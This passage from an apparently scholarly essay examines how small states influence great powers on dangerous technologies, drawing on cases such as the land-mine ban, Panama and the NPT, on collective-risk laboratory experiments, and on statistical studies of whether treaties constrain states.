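In response to the land-mine ban, American officials kept explaining why they needed mines in Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink treat this as a sign that the officials recognised the norm, because otherwise there would have been nothing to explain. The two scholars deliberately keep the existence of a norm separate from any change in behaviour. A change in behaviour is harder to show, since a government would have to give up a weapon that its own armed forces still wanted, and do so because of disapproval. Norms can also weaken when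 circumstances change. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the mine treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

Christine Ingebritsen's 2002 article on Scandinavia is the standard account of small states as norm entrepreneurs. By Long's summary, she credited the Scandinavian countries with an outsize role in promoting norms on conflict resolution and the environment. They could do this partly because their reputation, based on how they ran their own societies and conducted foreign policy, made their proposals seem sincere to other governments. This explanation is plausible, but mediation and sustainable development are easier causes than disarmament because a great power can endorse them without giving up a weapon.

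Poorer states have gained authority by emphasising their weakness. Drawing on more than eighty interviews, Corbett, Xu and Weller's *Norm entrepreneurship and diffusion 'from below' in international organisations* (2019) explains how "small island developing states" became a recognised group at the UN and how a similar label then spread to the World Trade Organization and beyond. It attributes this to the "competent performance of vulnerability". The islands' diplomats presented their countries as exceptionally exposed to harm, and were skilled enough to turn sympathy into formal recognition. Unlike most states that seek influence, these countries benefited from keeping a low position in the international hierarchy.

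The study is good evidence that the smallest states can change how international organisations classify and treat them. Getting a large state to stop doing something dangerous is harder, because a limit on weapons may require it to give up something it regards as essential to its security, whereas a label for vulnerable economies requires large states to make some concessions.

### Inputs, territory and markets

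A state that controls something a possessor needs can threaten to withhold it. Long's main example is oil. In the early decades, British and American companies gained more power from Middle Eastern oil than the states where it was found, which shows that a state can have a resource without controlling it. Once they had control, those states used it first to demand higher prices and a larger share, and only later to pursue wider aims. When Long wrote, nine of the twelve active members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, had fewer than thirty million people.

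Location can also give a state leverage. Iceland received economic and diplomatic benefits from Britain and the United States while they needed its territory in the Second World War and the Cold War. After 2001, governments in Central Asia obtained military and economic aid by playing great powers against one another. Very few small states have a market large enough to matter to a state with the technology, so they have to pool their markets, as the members of a climate club would. In AI, the obvious source of leverage is the Dutch company that makes the machines for producing advanced chips.

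Threatening to withhold a supply works best when the state that has the technology has no good substitute and would lose much by seizing the supply. The pressure tends to weaken with use, because the first threat gives that state a reason to look for other suppliers. It can also provoke coercion against the state making the threat. If controlling the supply provides influence, concessions should grow when the state with the technology becomes more dependent and shrink when an alternative appears. Concessions that stay the same throughout probably have another cause.

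### Money, inspectors and neutral ground

Two rival states that have a dangerous technology may both want to limit it, but each may fear that the other will cheat. A state without it can make cheating easier to detect by offering inspectors, laboratories or land for monitoring equipment. In 2007 Britain and Norway began working on how inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons could confirm that a warhead had been dismantled without learning how to build one. They rehearsed an inspection with their roles reversed, so Norway played the nuclear power. The work addressed an obstacle to disarmament, but no treaty yet uses the methods they developed.

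Helping to verify an agreement requires technical skill and the trust of both sides. States that have the technology may also prefer to rely on their own satellites and intelligence services, or refuse to let anyone in. The best evidence of influence would be a possessor that rejected an agreement for lack of verification, then accepted it once outsiders offered to help verify it. Money is simpler to provide, but it may only replace what a possessor would have paid itself, and most small states cannot afford to buy concessions.

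Mediators and hosts help in a similar way. They carry messages, suggest wording and provide a place where both sides can meet without either having to regard it as a defeat. *Small State Foreign Policy* cites the argument that a neutral state protects itself by offering diplomatic and humanitarian services, which make it more useful to large states than it would be as an ally or a conquest. But mediation works only if the parties already want to talk, and a mediator who depends on their invitations will hesitate to criticise them. A host has influenced the outcome, rather than only provided a venue, if its own proposals appear in the agreement or if talks that had failed elsewhere succeeded after it became involved.

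### Legal cases

The International Peace Institute's *Small States and the Multilateral System* (2024) says that small states actively champion international law, including through the International Court of Justice. Both parties are formally equal in court, and one good legal team can argue a case against a great power. If the small state wins, the ruling may restrict what the other government's lawyers will approve, give that government's domestic opponents an argument, or justify penalties against it.

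Antigua and Barbuda, with about 100,000 people, won a World Trade Organization case against American restrictions on online gambling. The United States did not comply. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, which was too little to make a country as large as the United States change its law.

Vanuatu's government said in 2018 that it might sue fossil-fuel companies and other countries over climate change. It later led a campaign for the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. The court advised in July 2025 that states have legal duties to protect the climate, but advisory opinions are not binding.

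A state can bring a binding case only if the court has jurisdiction, and states that have the technology can often withhold their consent. The Marshall Islands met this obstacle when it sued nuclear-armed states. A favourable ruling is an early step, and its influence is best judged by whether states later change their laws, abandon programmes or cite the decision in official legal advice.

### Declining to acquire the technology

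When a state that could build a dangerous technology chooses not to, fewer actors are able to cause a disaster. The choice may also reassure the state's neighbours, who then have less reason to build the technology themselves, and it shows that a country can be secure and respected without the technology. Sweden and Switzerland considered building nuclear weapons during the Cold War and decided against it.

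Only states that could realistically build a weapon can contribute by choosing not to. If a country could never have afforded one, its neighbours learn nothing new from its promise not to build it. Restraint can also depend on an ally's weapons, as Norway's does. To show that one state's abstention led to another's, a researcher would need records in which the second government discussed the first one's choice and treated it as a reason. Without such records, the researcher can't rule out that both states abstained because they faced similar costs or pressure from the same protector.

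### Influence within an alliance

Many small states seek influence through a protector. Robert Keohane's review essay *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969) ranked states by how much they can hope to affect the international system. Some can do so through a small group or an alliance, but the weakest need groups so large that each member has little say. Keohane also drew on work in which Olson and Richard Zeckhauser applied to alliances Olson's point about how the small exploit the great. A great power will usually defend its allies for its own reasons, so its threat to abandon a small one may not be believable.

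Small allies have some room to bargain. In a later essay, which Long summarises, Keohane argued that the open American system of government let small allies appeal to the country's sense of mission or win the support of particular agencies. *Small State Foreign Policy* also cites research showing that alliances give members ways to restrain one another. An ally may be able to argue privately against a dangerous programme that an outsider could only condemn.

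A small ally usually needs the alliance more than the great power does. In the 1980s, New Zealand barred ships that might carry nuclear weapons, and in 1986 the United States suspended its commitment to defend the country. New Zealand kept its ban, but the United States continued its policy of not disclosing which ships carried nuclear weapons. The ban gave New Zealand control over its own ports without changing how its ally operated elsewhere.

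### Who takes part, and what wealth adds

All these activities need people. *Small State Foreign Policy* cites a report that only two Tuvaluans working in the newly independent country had university degrees. Many small states still lack diplomatic missions where important organisations have their headquarters, according to The Round Table's *Climate change and the active participation of small states in international organisations*, and island states have pooled their efforts in New York through the Alliance of Small Island States.

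The political scientist Diana Panke has measured which states speak in international negotiations. In environmental negotiations, she attributes differences in how outspoken states are to how much the subject matters to them. In a study of 100 security negotiations, she found that some states spoke often and others said nothing. States with more money and political capacity were more active, as were those that gave military matters a high priority. Smaller and poorer states were more likely to rely on larger ones. In a broader set of 520 negotiations, equal speaking rights were least useful to small states that had neither a supportive regional group nor a government able to prepare positions effectively.

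Her interviews help explain this. One diplomat from a mission of seven said his country concentrated on climate change and ignored most other subjects. He also said the Marshall Islands had a single representative. Singapore and Luxembourg, by contrast, were active partly because their diplomats received instructions before negotiations began. Uruguay spoke more than its size would suggest, partly because it sometimes spoke for the South American trade bloc Mercosur.

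Speaking shows that a state participates, but not that it influences the outcome. Panke's case studies suggest that small states have the most influence when each state has one vote or decisions require unanimity, and when they concentrate on a few issues, chair meetings and start persuading others early. In *Manoeuvring at the Margins*, Jones and Deere Birkbeck conclude that small states can decisively influence outcomes, based on the views of more than eighty trade negotiators from thirty such states. But these negotiators were describing their own work and may have overestimated its effect.

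Wealth helps with most of these problems. It pays for expert staff, missions in several cities and delegations large enough to attend parallel meetings for years. It can also fund laboratories, monitoring stations and other countries' travel. Klock and Castro (2020) study how poorer states compensate for small delegations in environmental talks by adding delegates from outside government, sending more experienced negotiators or keeping the same people on the team. For catastrophic technologies, scientific capacity may be the most valuable thing money buys, because a state that cannot assess a possessor's claims has to take them on trust.

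Wealthy small states still need a protector. Wealth may even make them more dependent, since they rely heavily on trade that larger navies protect.

Wealth does not guarantee credibility with poorer states. They may think a rich ally of a state with the technology is speaking for that state, and that its call for strict controls is an attempt to keep useful technology from others. Aid can win votes without removing this suspicion. It is also harder for a rich country to claim the authority that comes from vulnerability, although Singapore, which is rich, is on the UN's list of small island developing states. Partnerships between rich and poor states could combine money with credibility, provided the poorer partners help decide the aims.

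### Does a great power have to agree first?

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, doubt that any of this changes much. In their view, small states succeed when a great power already agrees or does not care, and fail when it objects to something that matters. David Vital argued in 1967 that external threats left small states with little real independence. According to Long, Keohane replied that Vital had set the standard too high by concentrating on unaligned small states acting alone. Scholars also disagree about how weak states respond to threats. *Small State Foreign Policy* contrasts Stephen Walt's claim that weaker states are more likely to side with the strong and Eric Labs's finding that weak states rarely do so.

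Success rates cannot settle whether small states influence great powers. Suppose small states make forty proposals. Great powers favour twenty of them, of which fifteen pass, and oppose the other twenty, of which two pass. The overall success rate is about 43 per cent, but only the two proposals that passed despite opposition are evidence of influence. If small states had anticipated the opposition and made only the first twenty proposals, their success rate would have been 75 per cent, but they would have had no more influence. Counting only the proposals that great powers opposed can also understate influence, because a small state may have privately persuaded a great power before the records begin, so that the great power seems to have agreed from the start.

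The two explanations lead to different expectations about what researchers should find.

| What to observe | If a great power must already agree | If small states can change its position |
|---|---|---|
| Its position before the campaign | In favour or indifferent | Opposed |
| Order of events | Its own policy changes first | The campaign comes first |
| What it gives up | Little that it wanted | Something it used or planned to use |
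| Reasons in its internal records | Its own security and costs | Lost votes, access, allies or reputation |
| Proposals it opposes | Nearly all fail or leave it unaffected | Some succeed, mostly where small states have leverage |

Small and middle-sized states created the International Criminal Court and the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines without American support. The United States joined neither, and it had already suspended exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992. These cases show that small states can create treaties against a great power's wishes, but they are largely consistent with the claim that small states rarely make a great power give up something it values.

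Panama is a better test because the United States had something that Panama wanted. Long credits Panama with using its position around the canal to change American policy in major ways over nearly a decade. In 1973 it brought the UN Security Council to Panama City, where the United States had to veto a resolution on the canal. Four years later the United States agreed to hand the canal over by the end of 1999. A realist can reply that the canal had become less important to the American navy, whose largest aircraft carriers could not fit through it. That would explain why the United States could accept giving up the canal, but it had little reason to do so unless Panama made staying difficult.

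## Laboratory games and survey experiments

Experimenters can run the same negotiation dozens of times and change one condition at a time, such as how stubborn one side is, which historians cannot do with real talks like those the United States held over the Panama Canal.

### Paying to avoid a shared loss

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a game that many later researchers adapted. Six players receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reaches €120, the players keep the rest of their money. If it falls short, they lose that money with a probability they know from the start. Barrett's 2013 treaty example, with its €20 contributions, uses the same figures.

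A fair share is €2 a round, which leaves each player with €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays and the risk of loss is 90 per cent, each player has a 10 per cent chance of keeping €40, which is worth €4 on average. Ten groups played at each of three risk levels.

| Risk of losing everything | Kept if all pay a fair share | Expected if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
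| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At the lowest risk, failure was the sensible result, because players did better on average by keeping their money and taking the chance. The failures at 90 per cent are more worrying, because half the groups missed the target even though everyone would have gained from reaching it. Each player could hope that the others would pay more. If five players paid €24 each, the sixth could pay nothing and keep €40. A group that waited too long could not catch up, since six players could add at most €24 in a round.

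If governments behave at all like these players, those that think a disaster is unlikely will pay little to avoid it. States without a technology would then have good reason to spend money convincing possessors that the risk is large. But half the groups failed even when they knew the risk was 90 per cent, so better information may not be enough.

### Rich players who pay first

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, added inequality and pledges to the game. They randomly assigned 240 students in Magdeburg, Germany, to forty groups of six, all with a 50 per cent risk of loss. A computer made the payments in the first three rounds. In half the groups it took €2 a round from everyone. In the other half it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the rest, so three "rich" players entered the fourth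 round with €40 and the "poor" ones with €28. Some groups could also make non-binding pledges, at two points in the game, about how much they intended to pay.

| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 5 of 10 succeeded | 7 of 10 succeeded |
| Unequal groups | 2 of 10 succeeded | 6 of 10 succeeded |

With only ten groups of each kind, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between five and two about a third of the time, so the evidence that inequality does harm is only suggestive. The evidence that pledges help unequal groups is somewhat stronger but also falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

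Inequality changed how much players could gain by contributing. If everyone paid €2 in each remaining round, a rich player would finish with €26, compared with an expected €20 if nobody paid. A poor player could expect €14 either way, so had no financial reason to contribute unless the rich paid more than an equal share.

In the eight unequal groups that succeeded, the rich paid enough extra that rich and poor each contributed about €20 over the whole game. The first free payment by rich players averaged €3.17 in these groups and €2.06 in the twelve that failed. In the failing groups the rich still chose to pay about twice as much as the poor, but this did not make up for the €12 that the computer had already taken from each poor player. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the poor but only 62 per cent of the rich agreed that the rich should have paid more in the later rounds.

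Tavoni and colleagues conclude that early leadership by rich countries is instrumental in avoiding disaster. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than for the effect of pledges, because the researchers assigned wealth and pledges at random but let the players decide who paid first. Rich players who paid early may have been more cooperative to begin with, and so also paid more later. Researchers could test the conclusion better by making the early payment on behalf of randomly chosen rich players and seeing whether poor players responded.

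Poorer players sometimes make up for what richer players fail to contribute. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), six players started with between €20 and €60, and the poorer ones bore a disproportionate part of the effort. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) also found that poorer players gave a larger share of their money than richer players did. A group can therefore reach its target while sharing the burden unfairly, and early payment by the rich is probably helpful but not essential.

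These results give wealthy states, including small ones, a reason to offer money before asking poorer states to pay for inspections or safer laboratories. They are less useful for thinking about disarmament, because one player in the game can contribute money in place of another, while a state such as Norway cannot dismantle Russia's warheads.

### Known and unknown thresholds

The players in Magdeburg knew they needed exactly €120. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know how much they need. They divided 400 students into forty groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid each group member €0.05. If the group bought too few, every member lost money. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a personal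 contribution, but neither was binding.

When the students knew that they needed 150 chips and would otherwise lose €15 each, eight of ten groups succeeded. In each of the two groups that failed, a single player had bought far fewer chips than promised. All ten groups succeeded when the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20.

The other twenty groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips. They contributed fewer than 80 on average. Sixteen groups failed to reach even 100, which made disaster certain, and the remaining four faced at least an 80 per cent chance of it. Students in these twenty groups proposed higher targets than students in the other groups, averaging about 166 chips against about 150, but contributed roughly half as much. In the follow-up questionnaire, they explained that they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute.

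The difference arises because holding back a chip is much less risky for a player when the threshold is uncertain. If the group is about to buy 150 chips and everyone knows that 150 are needed, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, after allowing for the lost €0.05, but makes everyone lose €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group is about to buy 200, holding back one chip still saves €0.95 but raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which costs the player €0.15 on average. Every player has the same reason to hold back, so the total falls.

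Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. Their model predicts that, with a loss of €15, this will happen once the range of possible thresholds is wider than about 16 chips (15 ÷ 0.95). They report results for 500 students under five ranges. The figures for the narrowest and widest ranges match those from 2012, so the same 200 students appear to be counted in both sets of results.

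| Range of possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the second row each had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the disaster. In the third row, all ten groups suffered it, although the uncertainty was wider by only five chips in each direction. Trust broke down along with contributions, because the players no longer had a good reason to keep their word.

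Scientists who study a dangerous threshold may have to reduce the uncertainty about it a great deal before people change their behaviour. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) tested this with 240 people in groups of six. During the game, some groups received a warning that narrowed the range in which the threshold could lie. A warning within 10 per cent of the true threshold improved cooperation, though not reliably, while one within 30 per cent did not.

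How much uncertainty cooperation can withstand depends on the size of the loss. By Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, a loss of €100 would keep cooperation stable even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. A government that expected a technology to kill most of its citizens might therefore cooperate despite great uncertainty about where the danger begins. But it would have to believe that a threshold exists within the range, which the students could take for granted.

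### Larger groups

Olson expected large groups to do worse, and the laboratory evidence on this is mixed. In 1994 the economists Mark Isaac, James Walker and Arlington Williams compared groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 people in a game where contributions are added together. When each token contributed returned 30 per cent of its value to every member, the groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than the smaller ones. The comparison holds the personal return constant, which favours large groups. In many real problems a state's share of the benefit from its own effort shrinks as the number of states rises, which is the case that worried Olson.

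In weakest-link games, by contrast, pairs cooperated more than large groups did. Harrison and Hirshleifer found little free riding in experiments with pairs of players. In 1990 the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tried groups of 14 to 16, in which each person chose a number from 1 to 7. A player's earnings rose with the lowest number anyone chose and fell with the player's own number. Each player earned $1.30 a round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. By the tenth round, 72 per cent were choosing 1. When the same two people played the game together every round, 12 of 14 pairs settled on 7.

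No one in the large groups gained from another player's low number. Players chose low numbers because they doubted that everyone else would choose high ones, and one careless or nervous person was enough to prove them right. This is a serious problem for the argument that weakest-link dangers, such as laboratory leaks, call for universal agreements, because those agreements may be both the most valuable and the hardest to get everyone to trust. Inspection could help by giving each state a reason to believe that the others are taking precautions.

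Starting small may also help. In an experiment Roberto Weber published in 2006, groups that had twelve members from the start did badly at this kind of game. Some groups that began as pairs and slowly added members kept choosing high numbers as they grew, provided the newcomers had seen how the earlier members played. The result supports Downs and colleagues' view that organisations benefit from admitting members gradually. Climate diplomats have tried something similar. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, note that the joint announcement by the United States and China before the Paris talks is commonly read as an attempt to prompt less willing countries to act.

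Communication can also reduce the disadvantages of size, but it doesn't persuade everybody. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) describes a collective-risk game in which group size varied and some players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Groups that could communicate did better, even when they were culturally mixed. The messages helped cooperative players keep contributing after their group had fallen behind, but had no effect on committed free riders. If conferences work the same way, a large one may do more to sustain the efforts of willing states than to persuade a possessor that has decided against restraint.

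### Voting on a minimum number of members

In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) tested minimum-participation clauses by letting players vote on how many members an agreement needed. The most popular number became the rule, and each player then decided whether to join. If enough joined, the members had to contribute and the others benefited without contributing; otherwise, nobody contributed.

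In some versions of the game, the group earned the most if all its members contributed. Agreements formed in most of these trials, and most of them included everyone. In other versions, contributions from half the group were enough and any more were wasted. Agreements formed in just over half of these trials. The most efficient agreement, covering half the group, formed in 23 per cent of the trials, and an agreement covering everyone formed in 18 per cent.

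Players often refused to join the half-sized agreement even after the group had voted for it, giving up money to stop others from benefiting for free. McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of inequality, which Barrett's self-interested states do not have. The same economists later noted in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) that almost all environmental treaties contain minimum-participation clauses, although little is known about how well they work.

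Advocates of wide participation can cite this experiment to argue that a small-group agreement may collapse because its members resent the states left outside. Their opponents can reply that players who insisted on including everyone destroyed agreements that would have left all the players better off. The objection to free riders is also weaker when outsiders have nothing to restrain. France might resent paying for arms inspections that benefit Brazil for free, but it would have little reason to complain that Brazil hasn't dismantled any warheads, since Brazil has never had them.

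### An equal say and public confidence

Advocates of inclusive bodies often expect people to trust an organisation more when every country has a voice in it. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, tested this idea on about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Participants rated their confidence in an organisation from 0 to 10. All except a control group first read a sentence crediting the organisation with a good quality, such as open meetings or a timely response to crises. The survey covered the UN's work on military conflict, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund.

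Across the three cases together, all six qualities raised confidence. Support for democracy within countries had the largest effect, at 0.53 points, followed by efficient decision-making at 0.46. An equal say in decisions had the smallest, at 0.26. When the researchers examined each case separately, an equal say had no statistically significant effect in any of them, and none of the six qualities significantly affected confidence in the UN's climate work. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that people expect less of a climate body with so little authority, or that they had already made up their minds because of the recent Paris Agreement.

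A single sentence in an online survey is a mild treatment, and years of visible exclusion might matter more. The control group read no sentence at all, so part of the effect could come from reading something pleasant about an organisation. Even so, the results are discouraging for anyone who expects inclusive procedures alone to win over the public. They suggest that people care at least as much about whether an organisation acts promptly and does some good. The survey did not compare an organisation with broad membership to one with few members, and it measured citizens' confidence rather than their governments' compliance.

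National leaders' statements may affect an international organisation's popular legitimacy more than how the organisation works. In *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2020) presented almost 10,000 people in three countries with messages about five international organisations. Messages from governments and civil society groups had more effect than those from the organisations, and criticism had more effect than praise. A possessor state that wants to turn its citizens against a treaty therefore starts with an advantage.

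### Official arguments against the nuclear ban

American officials have used this advantage to try to discredit the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons among a public that largely favours disarmament. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) measured the effect in a national survey of 1,219 Americans. They showed some respondents the government's arguments and others information about what social groups thought.

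Both kinds of message increased opposition to the treaty but had little effect on people's existing opposition to nuclear weapons. The government's arguments worked best, especially the claims that the treaty would harm security and that it was badly designed as an institution. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023) re-examined the data and extended the analysis in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons replied in *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, restating their finding that such messages can significantly weaken support for the treaty.

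This matters for the strategy of stigma, in which states without a weapon hope to influence the states that have it through their voters. Respondents' dislike of nuclear weapons was fairly durable, so a campaign against the weapons themselves may be able to build on it. Support for a specific treaty looks easier for a hostile government to undermine. However, the survey measured reactions soon after people saw the messages, and supporters of a real treaty would have time to reply.

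### From players to governments

Barrett and Dannenberg's students had €31 at most, and the researchers set €20 of that aside so that nobody would lose their own money. People may be more generous with a windfall than a finance minister is with a budget. They may also be more careless, since nothing terrible happens if they fail, so it is hard to know whether small stakes make cooperation look easier or harder than it is. Tavoni and colleagues ran their sessions at the same university in Magdeburg, so several of the best-known results come from one pool of students.

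A more serious limitation is that these games included nothing like a great power. No player could reach the target alone, threaten the others or escape the common loss. The rich players in Magdeburg had €40 and the poor ones €28, whereas the United States has an economy hundreds of thousands of times the size of Tuvalu's.

Nearly every player in these games also had something useful to contribute, so enlarging a group added people who could pay. Most states that join a nuclear treaty, by contrast, have no warheads to give up. A closer test would let two players out of ten cause the disaster and allow the other eight only to offer money, inspect, complain or impose penalties. Researchers could then vary the number of other players and see whether the two behaved differently. This would give direct evidence on whether broad participation restrains those who can cause a disaster, which the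 existing games address only by analogy.

The surveys sample a representative public but do not measure how opinion affects policy. Most people rarely vote on arms control, and governments that do not hold free elections can ignore the public even more easily. In the United States, where voters could in principle insist on disarmament, the government campaigned against the treaty banning nuclear weapons even though the public favoured eliminating them.

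## Statistical studies of arms control and environmental treaties

Governments choose which treaties to join, unlike players in an experiment, who can be assigned to groups at random. Every statistical study of a real treaty therefore has to deal with the selection effect.

### How a useless treaty can look effective

Suppose ten of 100 states want a weapon. The other 90 join a treaty banning it, along with two of the ten that want it. Every state that wants the weapon starts a programme unless the treaty stops it.

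| | 92 members | 8 outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes if the treaty has no effect | 2 (2.2%) | 8 (100%) |
| Programmes if the treaty stops every member | 0 (0%) | 8 (100%) |

The gap between members and outsiders is about 98 percentage points if the treaty does nothing and 100 points if it works perfectly. Almost the whole gap is therefore a selection effect, and any effect of the treaty would show only in the behavior of the two members that want the weapon.

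India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and all but South Sudan have nuclear weapons. Of the many states that joined as non-nuclear-weapon states, only North Korea now has nuclear weapons, and it announced its withdrawal in 2003.

A better comparison would be between the two members that want the weapon and the eight outsiders that want it. But those two may have signed because they were already losing interest, perhaps after a rival collapsed. If they then gave up their programmes, the treaty would appear to have caused a decision they had nearly made already.

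### Simmons, von Stein and hidden motives

Researchers can control for the motives they can measure, such as a state's wealth, rivals and allies. They can also use matching, which pairs each treaty member with a non-member that resembles it on those measures. Neither method accounts for unrecorded motives, such as a leader's private doubts about a weapon.

Selection models try to account for states' hidden motives with two linked equations, one for joining a treaty and one for later behaviour. Some states join even though the first equation predicts that they are unlikely to. If those states also behave better than the second equation predicts, the model attributes part of their good behaviour to hidden motives and less of it to the treaty. The result depends on assumptions about how these motives are distributed, which researchers cannot check directly.

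The best-known dispute over these methods concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which countries promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries that had made this promise were less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that the conditions that led countries to sign might also explain why they complied. Using a selection model, she concluded that the promise itself did little to constrain them.

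Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection bias is a problem but argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain. The treaty in the 100-state example would do both if it stopped one of its two members that want the weapon. They also criticised von Stein's method for its strong assumptions and for being statistically inconsistent, meaning that it might not reach the right answer even with unlimited data. When they matched similar countries, they again found a substantial effect, close to the one Simmons had reported.

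Matching cannot rule out the hidden motives von Stein described, so the reply does not fully answer her. But it gives good reason to doubt that her model measured those motives correctly. Competent researchers disagreed about whether a single rule on currency restrictions worked, even though such restrictions are common and fairly easy to observe. Secret weapons programmes are rare and hard to observe, so the same question is much harder to answer for arms control.

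*Guest Post by Yon Lupu* describes another approach, which Lupu published in 2013. It treats ratifications like votes in a parliament and uses a state's record on many treaties to estimate how readily it makes commitments. Researchers can then compare a treaty's members with non-members that have similar records. The method accounts for some motives that economic statistics miss, but not for a state's reasons for wanting a particular weapon. India, for example, joined the conventions on biological and chemical weapons but refused to join the NPT.

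Self-selection also complicates studies of environmental agreements. Under the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, European countries and Canada promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. Members made large cuts, but when Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova accounted for self-selection in 2005, they found that the protocol had no discernible effect on emissions.

States also choose between kinds of treaty. Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, argue that democratic leaders expect to suffer politically at home if they break a legally demanding agreement, so they are more hesitant to join one. If so, the members of demanding treaties are unusually confident that they can comply, and that confidence partly explains their good record.

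### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty prevent weapons programmes?

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) is the most prominent attempt to separate the NPT's effect from the selection effect. It examines which countries pursued nuclear weapons and when, adjusting for differences between states that ratified the treaty and those that did not. After this adjustment, ratification was still associated with a lower likelihood of pursuing nuclear weapons, and the association held when Fuhrmann and Lupu varied the analysis.

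CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* gives two reasons why the treaty might work. The treaty gives states better information about what others are doing, which makes cheating riskier, and domestic politics encourages compliance. Inspections provide much of the information, because members without nuclear weapons must open their nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

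Other studies differ on the treaty's effect. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reproduces Fuhrmann and Lupu's table comparing 13 quantitative studies with varied results, and examines whether statistics can identify that effect.

More than 30 states have explored nuclear weapons, but far fewer started a serious weapons programme. A study may include thousands of observations, one for each country in each year, and still depend on a dozen or so decisions to start a programme. If a researcher changes the date of one programme, or reclassifies it as exploration, the study's estimate can change noticeably.

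Secrecy creates a further bias. An NPT member has more reason to hide a weapons programme than a country outside the treaty, since it is also breaking a promise. If members conceal their programmes better, researchers will miss more of them and overestimate the treaty's effect. Inspections push the estimate in the opposite direction, because they can expose programmes that would stay hidden in a country outside the treaty.

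CSIS also reports that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. This record is impressive, but it counts only finished weapons. North Korea separated plutonium for weapons while it was a member and tested a bomb only after it left. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes as members, though neither obtained a bomb.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's result is therefore moderately good evidence that joining reduced the chance of a weapons programme. Because they corrected for selection, it is more persuasive than a simple comparison of members and outsiders, but less so than a randomised experiment. We can't infer from it whether the treaty would have worked less well with 60 members than with 191.

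### A treaty or a cartel?

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) gives great-power enforcement a much larger role. In their account, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep nuclear weapons from spreading because they had learned how much a new nuclear state could disrupt their alliances. They forced some countries to comply, as members of a cartel might, but they could do this only because most countries complied voluntarily in exchange for what the treaty offered them.

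To test this, Coe and Vaynman assembled data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it. They report that the reactions support their theory. They also conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the regime substantially reduced proliferation. They infer this from their theory, which is less direct than estimating how many programmes the regime prevented.

In the 100-state example, such a regime could work even if membership had no effect. Suppose the great powers pressure all ten states that want the weapon and stop five of them, one of the two members and four of the eight outsiders. The regime has then cut the number of programmes from ten to five. But among the states that want the weapon, half of the members and half of the outsiders still have programmes, so even a perfect correction for selection would show no effect of joining.

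The secret nuclear programmes in Iraq and Libya fit Coe and Vaynman's account better than the view that ratification alone restrains states. So does American pressure on South Korea, an ally that ratified the NPT in 1975 while trying to acquire the means to build a bomb. In 1977, in what looks like collusion between rivals, the Soviet Union told the United States about an apparent nuclear test site in South Africa, which had not joined the treaty, and both governments wanted to stop the test.

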